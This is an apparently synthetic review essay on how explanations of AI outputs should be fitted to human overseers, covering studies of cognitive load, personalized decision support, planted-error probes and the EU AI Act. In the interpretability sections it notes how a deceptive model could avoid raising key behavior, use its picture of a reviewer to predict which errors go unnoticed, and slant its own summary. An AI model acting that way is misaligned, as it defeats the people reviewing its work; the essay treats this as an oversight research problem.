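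The main obstacle to applying this research to oversight is that nearly all of it measures learning. A student reads an explanation to remember it, but an overseer reads one to decide whether an output is wrong and may never need it again. Redundant text still takes up an expert's time, which matters when they have 15 seconds for each decision. Whether it also makes experts miss errors is a separate question. Motivation may matter as well. Tetzlaff and colleagues suggest that heavy support can make knowledgeable learners feel less in control. A bored reviewer might skip the whole panel, including the part they didn't already know.

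### Studies of load in AI explanations

Research on AI explanations partly supports this argument, mainly its claim about novices. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, AI-written text raised perceived understanding by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gains among people who had seen the fewest explanations of this kind before. The researchers suggest that the text may reduce cognitive load, but the ratings don't measure load, and nobody in the study had to catch an error.

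The text had six parts, including a description of the type of chart, instructions for reading it and an analogy. A data scientist who reads such charts every day would need only the part about the case at hand, so cognitive load theory predicts the rest would get in the way. The study couldn't test this well, because the researchers excluded people with doctorates to avoid specialists. If the text helps novices more but doesn't hinder experts, that difference is no reason to withhold it from anyone.

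In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) looked more closely at the mental work involved. Their 340 participants tried to predict an AI's classifications of wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw a weight for each attribute, to multiply by the attribute's value before adding up the results. Others saw rules as a decision tree, and a third group saw a mixture of weights and rules. The participants also had to change one attribute so that the AI would give a different answer.

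Weights worked best for the wines, whose attributes simply added up, and rules worked best for the mushrooms, whose attributes combined in more complicated ways. People could use the rules while looking at them but had trouble recalling them afterwards, and their predictions became less accurate. Changing the AI's answer was harder than predicting it because people had to reason backwards. When the numbers were large, people who tried to work out the approximate total did worse than those who looked for the attributes that counted most, as we would expect if running totals fill up working memory.

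Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not compare experts with novices. In a preliminary study, they replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. Their findings show how much the best format can depend on the data and the task. A designer who gives experts rules and novices weights without checking which format suits the problem may be adjusting for expertise when the data and task matter more.

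Better evidence about catching errors comes from a factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which *Can AI Help Explain AI?* uses as one of its scenarios. Inspectors used an AI to help them find faults in circuit boards. When heat maps were laid over pictures of the boards, the share of defects they found rose from 82% to 93%. Balanced accuracy, which also counts good boards wrongly rejected, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and the inspectors worked as fast as before. They already knew the product and needed to know where to look. A heat map on the picture shows them without any searching, which fits the research on split attention. But the experiment can't show that this placement caused the improvement, because no group saw the heat map in a separate window.

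### Explanations from a model that tracks what its user knows

A conversation can reveal what someone knows without a formal test. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that a large language model (LLM) should help people understand it by using conversation to infer what they know and where they are confused, and tailoring its explanations of itself to them. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal parts.

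The proposal has three components. The LLM offers clarifications and suggests what to look at next without waiting for a question. The explanation unfolds over many turns, so the user can object or ask for more. And the LLM and the user each build a mental model of the other. The LLM's picture of the user can be as simple as remembering that they said they know nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an organized map of what they have understood and misunderstood so far.

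Kim and colleagues argue that a model without a picture of what its reader already knows could meet that reader's needs only by luck or by writing at great length. An answer long enough to fill every possible gap would include a lot that any particular reader already knows, and cognitive load theory predicts that this redundant detail would make the answer harder to follow.

Some researchers hope that models can teach people concepts no human has yet discovered. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. If a model could identify these tasks for each person, it could choose its examples to fit.

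Their main precedent is a study by Schut and colleagues (2025) of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. The researchers searched the program's internal representations for chess concepts that went beyond human play, and picked positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. The study shows that such teaching is possible, but with only four players it is weak evidence of how well the teaching works in general.

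AlphaZero did not adapt to what the grandmasters knew and could not talk to them. They learned from examples alone, which fits the expertise reversal effect, since people who already know a subject well can manage with little guidance. A casual player would probably have learned nothing from the same moves. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could hold a conversation, detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and design puzzles for that gap. They present no experiment in which a model that tracks its user's knowledge teaches better than one that doesn't.

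Such an experiment would be hard to run. The user's replies help shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest using other LLMs in place of users in some tests, but still consider it essential to measure whether people do better at a real task, such as debugging a model.

Their most important reservation for oversight is that agentic interpretability is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that might be deceptive. A conversation follows what the user finds confusing, so it may never reach the behavior that matters most, and a deceptive model has no reason to bring it up. They recommend inspective methods for jobs such as checking a model for hidden goals. In June 2025, they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they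 saw this as a window in which people could catch up. The value of agentic interpretability for oversight depends on how long such a window lasts.

One proposal for questioning a model that might be lying is to switch parts of it off while asking it to explain what is happening, then compare its answers with what researchers observe. This would be a demanding test for a deceptive model, which would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control. The test works because researchers can observe the model's internals for themselves, which an ordinary overseer can't do. If the model under review also decides what to tell its reviewer, it could use detailed information about what the reviewer knows to predict which errors they are unlikely to notice. Having a separate system write the explanations would reduce this risk.

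Kim and colleagues also mention in passing that people differ in how they prefer to understand a subject, "e.g., visual or textual". They expect such differences even among experts who went to the same school and work on the same project. This claim concerns cognitive style rather than knowledge, so the evidence for the expertise reversal effect does not support it.

### One finding for two readers

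Most AI systems have overseers who are expert in one relevant subject and beginners in another. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the audiences for explanations by their knowledge of the technology and of the field where people use it. Engineers usually know a lot about the technology and little about the field, while doctors are the reverse. Auditors know something about both, and patients know little about either. Tailoring an explanation therefore depends on which details each reader lacks, and giving novices more detail is too crude a rule.

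Consider an invented example. A hospital uses an AI model to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Researchers studying the model's internals find a feature (a pattern of activity that responds to something specific) that responds to the word "PORTABLE", which some scanners print in the corner of the image. A machine-learning engineer could receive this version:

> Feature 2113 in layer 18 fires on the "PORTABLE" label. On 400 test scans with the label, the model reported pneumonia in 120. Ablating the feature changed 30 of those reports to clear. Radiologists found pneumonia in 6 of the 30 and none in the other 24. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so the label was probably associated with severe illness in the training data. All the scans came from one hospital.

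A physician at the hospital could receive this one:

The word "PORTABLE" in the corner of a scan makes the model more likely to report pneumonia. Researchers found the part of the model that responds to the word and switched off only that part to see which results depended on it. The model had reported pneumonia in 120 of 400 test scans with the label. With that part off, it reported 30 of those 120 as clear. Radiologists found pneumonia in 6 of the 30. All the scans came from one hospital.

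The engineer needs to know why hospitals use portable scanners, which the physician already knows. The physician needs to know what it means to switch off part of a model, which the engineer does every week and calls ablation. The feature's number lets the engineer repeat the test but would be useless to the physician. If the two swapped explanations, the physician would get stuck on "ablating", and the engineer would read about a routine procedure without learning what portable scanners have to do with pneumonia.

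The finding, the counts and the limits of the test must stay the same for both readers. When shortening the text for a busy physician, the easiest detail to drop is that six patients did have pneumonia. Omitting it would be dangerous because the physician would then think the label had caused only false alarms, and might start dismissing the model's warnings on portable scans. An engineer who didn't know about the six might delete the feature and consider the problem solved. Both readers also need to know that the scans came from one hospital, because either might apply the result elsewhere.

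Dhar and colleagues would separate the two further, recommending explanations of internal mechanisms for developers and explanations of how inputs affect outputs for people such as doctors who use the results. That is a sensible starting point, but the physician here also needs to know that the researchers intervened in the model. Without knowing this, the physician can't rule out that the model reports more pneumonia on portable scans because those patients really are sicker.

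They also caution against relying on job titles. Some physicians have trained neural networks, and some engineers have spent ten years on medical imaging. A few questions before the first session would sort people better than their titles. Learning and the Brain similarly advises teachers to begin each unit with questions that show what the class already knows.

### Knowledge and training in the EU AI Act

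The EU AI Act refers to people's knowledge in its rules on AI literacy, which it defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, taking into account people's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

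The rules for overseers of high-risk systems are stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The July amendments did not change this wording or Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, warns that overseers can misinterpret output when explanations assume knowledge they don't have, and recommends testing explanation tools with the people who will do the overseeing.

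None of this is binding on high-risk systems yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

These provisions concern knowledge, experience and training, and they don't mention personality or cognitive style. This gives some support for treating knowledge as the difference that matters, but the law does not require anyone to tailor explanations. Article 4 is about educating staff, and Article 26 is about choosing and supporting overseers. A hospital could comply by assigning only experienced radiologists, training them all to read the AI's explanations and giving them all the same display. Successful training would also reduce the differences in knowledge that explanations could be tailored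 to.

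## The case for choosing support from each overseer's measured performance

A questionnaire can at best predict how well an overseer will do with a given explanation, and it may be simpler to measure their performance directly. An organization could record how often each person errs with each kind of help and with none, then show them whatever has worked best for them on similar cases. It doesn't need to know why that works. If a reviewer misses fewer database errors with a diagram than with a summary, the diagram is the right choice whether the cause is a visual style, a gap in their knowledge or a habit of skimming text.

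Choosing support from an overseer's measured performance only works if people's errors are consistent enough to learn from. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found some consistency in two experiments with 159 and 316 people. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and chose each alien's medicine by solving a logic puzzle, sometimes with advice from an AI. How often they accepted wrong advice in the first half of a session predicted how often they did so in the second half, while standard personality traits were only marginally related to it. With a mix of AI support, only the people who overrelied less were more accurate than both people working alone and the AI by itself.

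### An algorithm that learns from each person's errors

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, turned the idea into a tool called Modiste. It uses a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, to find which form of support works best for each case the person has to judge. The options include an AI's prediction, a poll of human experts and no help.

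Let r(x, a) be the chance that a particular person gets case x wrong when given support a. A policy π is a rule that picks a form of support, π(x), for each case. Modiste looks for the policy that minimizes the person's average error rate over all cases:

L(π) = E[r(x, π(x))]

The best policy gives each case the form of support with the lowest error rate, r. Nobody knows these error rates for a new person, so Modiste estimates them. In the version that worked best, it picks support at random for the first 25 cases. For each later case, it finds the eight most similar cases in the person's record and compares how often the person erred with each form of support. It usually shows the form with the lowest error rate, but about one time in ten it picks at random to keep collecting data on the others. After every case, it records whether the person was right.

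Suppose a code reviewer can get either a written summary of a change or highlighted lines, and a change to the login code comes in. Among the eight most similar earlier changes, the reviewer saw summaries for five and misjudged three of them (60%). They saw highlights for the other three and misjudged one (33%). Modiste will therefore show highlights with 95% probability (the 90% of the time it follows the estimates, plus half of the remaining 10%).

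The reviewer sees the highlights and gets this one wrong. When another login change arrives, the latest case is among the eight most similar, replacing an older one that the reviewer misjudged with a summary. Both forms now have two errors in four cases, a 50% error rate. One wrong answer has erased the highlights' 27-point lead because each estimate rests on only a few cases. For a change to the page layout, Modiste would use a different set of similar cases. If the reviewer had made no errors in four layout changes with summaries and one in four with highlights, it would probably show a summary.

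### Blurred animals and exam questions

Bhatt and colleagues first tested Modiste on simulated people, whose error rates they took from 20 real participants. Some of these simulated people did best with different support for different kinds of case. On an image task, Modiste brought their error rate to within 8 percentage points of the lowest achievable, compared with 27 points for the best single form of support and 15 points for a population-wide policy, which took a majority vote among policies learned for ten people. On exam questions, Modiste came within 5 points of the minimum, and the best alternatives came within 12. Personalization had no advantage for simulated people who did equally well with every form of support, because every policy came within about a point of the minimum.

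The researchers then recruited 30 people to classify 100 images of five kinds of animal. They corrupted every image except the birds, so that people would need help with the rest. They also set up the help so that the AI was right only about deer and cats, and the poll of human labelers was informative only about horses and frogs. People using Modiste made fewer errors by the end than people under any other policy, including the population-wide one.

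This result is better evidence for fitting support to the case than for fitting it to the person. Nobody could make out the corrupted animals, so everyone needed the AI for deer and the poll for frogs. A good common policy could have provided both. The population-wide policy probably did worse because it was decided by a vote among ten noisy policies, not because its users had different needs. The comparison is also small, with five people per policy and only the last ten images counted for each.

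The second experiment left more room for people to differ. Fifty people answered 60 exam questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an older OpenAI language model. The model was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in each subject except mathematics, where it was right on 29% because the researchers had chosen questions it would often get wrong. Modiste's users did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Most participants did better overall with the model, so always showing its answers was already close to the best option for them.

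Modiste learned to withhold the model's mathematics answers from some people who were good at mathematics. But these people need that protection least, because they can see when an answer is wrong. One participant reported checking the model's mathematics and relying heavily on the model for everything else. An algorithm can add little when people already adjust their own reliance this well.

Under Modiste, people who relied on the model less sensibly, by accepting its wrong answers or rejecting its right ones, tended to make more errors (sensible reliance and error rate had a correlation of −0.47). This is partly true by definition, since accepting a wrong answer is an error, but these are still the people an employer would most want the tool to help.

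### When there is enough difference to learn

Tailoring to measured performance helps only if different people need different support for the same kind of case and the difference is large enough to detect. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors with one format and 60% with another. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the reviewer would need to see about 180 errors with each format. If 5% of an AI's outputs contain an error, that means reviewing 7,200 outputs of the same kind. If the catch rates were 90% and 50%, about nine errors with each format would be enough. Bhatt and colleagues built large gaps into the image task, so 100 images were enough to reveal them. Gaps between two decent explanations are likely to be much smaller.

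The same issue arises with far more data. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied an online science tutor that gives students help, such as a hint or a definition, after a wrong answer. The researchers used data from a million students to find which kind of help worked best on average for each question. In a live test over 166,000 practice sessions, students who got help chosen this way did better than students who got help chosen at random. The researchers then examined whether choosing help by the student's ability, response times and other features would improve results further. Some kinds of help did affect students differently, but the differences were often too small for personalization to improve results significantly. The best kind of help varied from question to question, so most of what the system could usefully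 learn was which help suited each question.

An organization could use this approach for oversight without profiling anybody. It would use the whole team's results to find the most effective explanation for each type of error, and pooling those results would give it enough data much sooner.

Modiste also counts every wrong decision equally, which is a limitation for oversight. Suppose 5 of 100 code changes are faulty. With a detailed explanation, a reviewer catches four of the five but rejects six good changes, making seven wrong decisions. With a short one, the reviewer catches only one faulty change and rejects one good one, making five wrong decisions. Modiste would choose the short explanation. If missing a fault were ten times as bad as rejecting a good change, the totals would be 16 for the detailed explanation and 41 for the short one, so the detailed one would be better. Changing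 the algorithm is easy, but someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a fault than to reject a good change.

A system that improves decisions may also reduce oversight. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI limited the actions that people could take in a wildfire-fighting game, and a bandit algorithm tuned how much choice they had left. In a study with 1,600 participants, people with this support did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI by itself. But outside a game, an overseer who can only choose from an AI's list can't correct an error that affects the whole list.

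### Preferred and effective explanations in a driving simulator

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2024) measured separately how often people accepted wrong advice. In their first study, 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with blocked roads. At each intersection, an AI suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture with highlighted areas. About 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that a suggestion was wrong if its explanation referred to something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio.

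People liked the sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with them than with highlighted pictures. The decision trees were the least popular and the slowest to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. When the researchers grouped people by their favorite format, they found no sign that each group did best with its favorite. They do not report how many people did best with a format other than their favorite, and a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate link between preference and performance.

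A second study, with 60 people, tested an algorithm that balanced the two. From each person's feedback and mistakes, it worked out one set of probabilities for showing the formats they liked and another for showing the formats they did well with. It then mixed the two:

chance of a format = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

The weight λ depended on a neural network's prediction of the person's next turn. If the network predicted with 80% confidence that the person would take the correct turn, λ was 0.8, and the person would mostly see what they liked. If it predicted a wrong turn with the same confidence, λ was 0.2, and past performance mattered more.

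Each participant tried the balanced method and one alternative. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced method than when the algorithm followed preferences alone or chose at random. Following preferences alone earned more positive feedback during the task, so an employer who tuned explanations to that feedback would have chosen the method with which people accepted more wrong suggestions.

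The balanced method showed no significant advantage over choosing by performance alone, or over giving everyone explanations in sentences. Silva and colleagues find the comparison with sentences encouraging, because the balanced method adapted to each person without a separate study to find the best format. That would be useful for a new tool, but the comparison involved only 12 people and can't show that the two approaches are equally good. On this evidence, a team that already knows its best format has no reason to switch to a personalized one.

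### Adjusting help to competence by subject

An overseer's record may vary more by subject than by format. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) is about professionals who use AI in subjects close to their own. A management consultant, for instance, may know enough about law to follow an AI's legal argument but not enough to find a flaw in it. Earlier remedies, such as prompts to stop and think, assume that people notice when they have left their area of competence, which Yang and Ma doubt.

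One proposal is to give the AI a profile that sorts subjects by whether the user's performance in them is strong, mixed or weak. In strong subjects, the AI answers directly, which fits the expertise reversal effect. In weak ones, it states its uncertainty and warns the user that the question is outside their expertise. In mixed ones, it chooses how to respond based on the content of the question.

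Their test paired exam questions with invented profiles. Given the profile of a language-technology researcher, the AI added warnings to 1 of 30 questions on machine learning and computer science and to all 30 on medicine and law. Given a literature professor's profile, it added warnings to all 30 computing questions and none of the 30 humanities questions. Four language models behaved broadly the same way with the first profile.

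This shows that models can follow a profile, but no human users took part, so Yang and Ma did not measure anyone's decisions. A warning on every medical answer doesn't show a reviewer which answers are wrong, and constant warnings may become as easy to ignore as permission prompts. The results for mixed subjects are harder to interpret. The AI added warnings to 22 of 30 psychology questions but only 1 of 30 in econometrics, although both subjects had the same label. Yang and Ma interpret this as sensitivity to how close a question is to the user's expertise, but it could equally mean that the AI gives no warning in a subject where the user overestimates their knowledge.

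The profiles also record declared rather than measured competence. Yang and Ma suggest that a later version could update them from evidence of how reliably the user evaluates answers, but they have not tested this. The change would make their proposal similar to Modiste.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods for learning from performance need correct answers to compare the overseer's decisions with. Modiste received the correct answer after every case, and the driving simulator could always calculate the best turn. Overseers of very capable AI may not have correct answers. If a model writes a security patch that nobody on the team could have written, it may be impossible to tell whether the reviewer was right to approve it.

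Scoring overseers only on the errors that come to light would make matters worse. If a reviewer approves five faulty changes and only two cause visible problems, the other three will be recorded as correct decisions. An explanation that makes subtly faulty changes look correct would then seem to work well, and the algorithm would show it more often.

The usual reply is to plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing attention. Adding an error to sound work can be far easier than producing the work. For example, a person who couldn't design an encryption protocol may still be able to delete one of its checks. Measuring false alarms is harder because it requires outputs known to be correct.

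The best direct test is *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), which used the alien-patient task again. An earlier reinforcement-learning system had adapted to need for cognition, among other things, while this study planted wrong AI recommendations, called probe questions, to find out who overrelied. It defined overreliers as the half of participants who accepted wrong advice most often. Responses to only two well-chosen probes predicted with over 90% accuracy which half a person would fall into on later puzzles, compared with 50% for guessing.

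They expected easy puzzles to make better probes than hard ones, because almost anyone might accept the AI's wrong answer to a hard puzzle, but only someone who isn't checking would accept a wrong answer to an easy one.

A second experiment used two probes to choose each person's support for the rest of the session. Overreliers, for example, did not see the AI's recommendation when the AI was uncertain. People who checked the AI's advice could still see the recommendation, since even a wrong one might help them reach the answer quickly. The tailored support improved overreliers' accuracy, but the other participants did about equally well with every kind of support. If that includes the support designed for overreliers, an employer could give that support to everyone and skip the probes. Tailoring might still save time, since people with tailored support were, on average, as fast as people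 with the alternatives or faster.

### From planted errors to real work

Swaroop and colleagues gave people probes and later puzzles of the same type in a single session. They expect a person's tendency to overrely to change with the task and perhaps from day to day, so an employer would have to keep measuring it. They also found signs that early support changed how people later used AI advice. An algorithm that tests different explanations on an overseer may therefore change the behavior it measures.

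Breast screening offers a longer test of whether performance on known cases carries over to everyday work. Australian mammogram readers can take test sets of 60 cases, about 20 of which contain confirmed cancers. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 readers' test results with their cancer detection rates at work in the two years before and two years after the test year. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more at work afterwards, with a correlation of 0.69.

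That correlation is strong, but it is with the change in a reader's detection rate, not its level, so it does not show that the best readers in the test were the best at work. The changes are also noisy. A typical reader examined about 3,800 mammograms a year and, at the initial rate of 55 cancers per 10,000, would have found about 42 in two years. Chance would often move that number by six or seven. The readers who improved had also started from lower rates on average, so some would probably have improved without the test.

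Readers who improved had raised more false alarms in the test. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 66.5%, compared with 83% for readers whose detection rates fell. Some of them may have found more cancers mainly by suspecting cancer more readily. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports a similar pattern in radiologists who practiced on known cases with immediate feedback. In a second session, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher but their specificity was 18.5% lower. The sessions used different test sets, which may account for part of the change. An employer who gives reviewers feedback on planted errors should check whether they are getting better at recognizing faults or just rejecting more work.

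Cancers are also about 60 times as common in the test sets as in real screening, where readers find one in roughly 180 cases. Readers who expect a cancer on every third image may look harder than they do at work. Hiding planted errors in the normal workload would avoid this, but only if the errors are rare. If one in every 50 outputs had a planted error, a reviewer would have to check 18,000 outputs to see the 360 errors needed to detect the 10-point gap between formats. At 200 outputs a day, that would take 90 working days, and the reviewer's knowledge may have changed by then. Sorting people into two broad groups with a couple of probes is much more practical than learning each person's best format for every kind of case.

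Planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI makes. A deleted security check may be easier to spot than a subtle flaw in an otherwise sensible design, and people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of. The same model's past errors are a better source than invented ones, but they include only the errors that someone found.

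## The case for giving every overseer the same explanation

Every kind of tailoring requires an organization to measure its overseers first, whether with a questionnaire, a knowledge test or planted errors. Supporters of a common explanation would put that effort into improving the explanation instead. They doubt that the differences between overseers are large or stable enough to justify tailoring.

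Supporters also see advantages in having only one explanation. A team can test it with planted errors and know what every overseer will see from then on. If one reviewer catches 70% of errors and another 58%, their manager knows that different explanations didn't cause the gap. When a faulty change gets through, an investigator can look at the explanation the reviewer saw and ask whether anyone could have spotted the fault from it. If the explanation itself is misleading, everyone who uses it has a chance to notice and warn the others.

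Nimmo and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, ask whether personalization is a "rabbit hole". In their own experiment, personality and experience made little difference to how laypeople used explanations. They suspect that researchers keep studying such characteristics partly because recruitment platforms supply the data, and partly because differences between users are an easy way to explain why a system works for some people and not others. They want designers to start with the needs of larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators. This is a moderate version of the case for uniform explanations, since it allows engineers and physicians to receive different explanations but gives all physicians the same one.

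### A record that colleagues can share

Kim and colleagues raise a version of this argument against their own proposal, in which a model explains itself through a conversation fitted to each user. Older interpretability methods produce an artifact, such as highlighted pixels or a list of the training examples that most influenced an answer. People can share it, criticize it and reach agreement because everyone sees much the same thing. A conversation produces no comparable artifact, so Kim and colleagues suggest asking the model for a summary report at the end, like meeting notes. People can use the report to check their understanding, and can correct it until it is good enough.

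A summary of each overseer's conversation with a model gives colleagues and auditors a record, but it doesn't make the explanations comparable. Suppose two reviewers question a model about the same change to some login code. One asks about speed and the other about failed logins, and only the second conversation reveals that a security check is missing. Accurate summaries of the two conversations would cover different subjects, and someone who read only the first couldn't tell that anything had been left out. Someone who read both would see the difference, but most changes have only one reviewer.

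The model under review would also write the summary of its own questioning. Kim and colleagues warn that a model's picture of its user may affect its behavior in subtle and unwanted ways, which could include both its answers and the summary. A full transcript would be a more reliable record of what the reviewer saw, but it would be longer and have the same gaps.

An organization could close the gaps by requiring every report to answer a fixed list of questions, such as which tests failed and what the model did not check. Reviewers could then compare reports line by line. But a report like this is itself a common explanation, and reviewers would get more from it before the decision than after. The conversation would then be optional, and supporters of a common explanation have no reason to oppose that.

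### Arguments for and against an answer

If every overseer gets the same explanation, a badly designed one misleads the whole team. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several designs. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each design, because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each person saw the AI model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every judgment they got right.

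One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show. A fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would score about 50%.

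| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy of judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

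People who saw only the argument for the answer accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but they also accepted more wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 7 percentage points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace were just as accurate overall, but only because they accepted more right answers. They accepted as many wrong ones as people who saw no explanation. The two-sided version would therefore be better for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

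Palod and colleagues make stronger claims than these figures support. They say only the two-sided version improved on both counts, but the summary did too, by smaller margins. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but by their own definition every kind of explanation lowered it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 7 points is about the size of its standard error. The two-sided design is promising, but this experiment can't establish that it works better than showing no explanation.

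It might also become less effective with repeated use. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI's answer was right, and the argument against it mostly listed mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, like getting a sign wrong. A reviewer who sees such a list beside every correct answer may soon stop reading it.

Whether one design can serve everyone depends partly on how it works for people who know different amounts. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The accuracy of their judgments varied accordingly:

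| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Among people who thought they might solve the problem, two-sided arguments gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (36%, compared with 51% for no explanation). Among people who could not solve it, the reasoning trace did slightly better on both measures. Two-sided arguments were therefore within about two points of the best option for everyone who didn't already know the answer.

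People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with the two-sided arguments, which looks like the expertise reversal effect. If the effect is real, it counts against giving everyone the same explanation. But the 61.5% seems to come from only 13 judgments, based on how the percentages divide. These participants had also written down their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have changed how they used any explanation that came with it. And the same person could know one answer but not the next, so a profile of the person would be a poor guide to which explanation they needed.

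### Evidence that overseers can check

Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants couldn't check, and explanations may help least with such problems. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A designer can make checking easier for everyone by putting the evidence next to the claim.

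*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of an AI's fact-checking verdicts. It gave 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from the AI, and asked them to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

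About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence was a link to an outside page, only 10% to 28% clicked it. People accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either figure. The experiment shows that fluent explanations need not increase overreliance when people can easily check them, but it can't show that evidence reduces overreliance, because every group had the documents.

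However, explanations did reduce checking. Without one, 83% of people opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Warren and colleagues had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics, a habit that is easy to exploit. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, 20 times what the AI grading workshops allowed per answer. In early trials without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI.

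When there is no time to read whole documents, an explanation can still point to the details that matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, then gave a final answer. Teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

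Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations. Good reasoning and a grasp of the question were among the best predictors that the AI was right, while players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Citing evidence was the only feature among the top six predictors of both the AI's accuracy and the players' choices. Requiring every explanation to cite evidence is therefore an attractive rule for a common design, but the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the better AI systems may have cited more clues. If so, making a weak system quote the question would make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Players also gave explanations as the reason for only about 4% of their revisions, compared with 55% for agreement with or between the AI teammates.

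Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single form of explanation is enough for all tasks. This is a reason to give fact-checkers and code reviewers different explanations, but two fact-checkers working on the same claim could still receive the same one.

### Making people think first

Another general approach is to interrupt overseers before they accept the AI's advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and medicine and aviation used it, through checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, long before AI researchers did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, and with what. In the first version, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, in the second they had to wait 30 seconds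 for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

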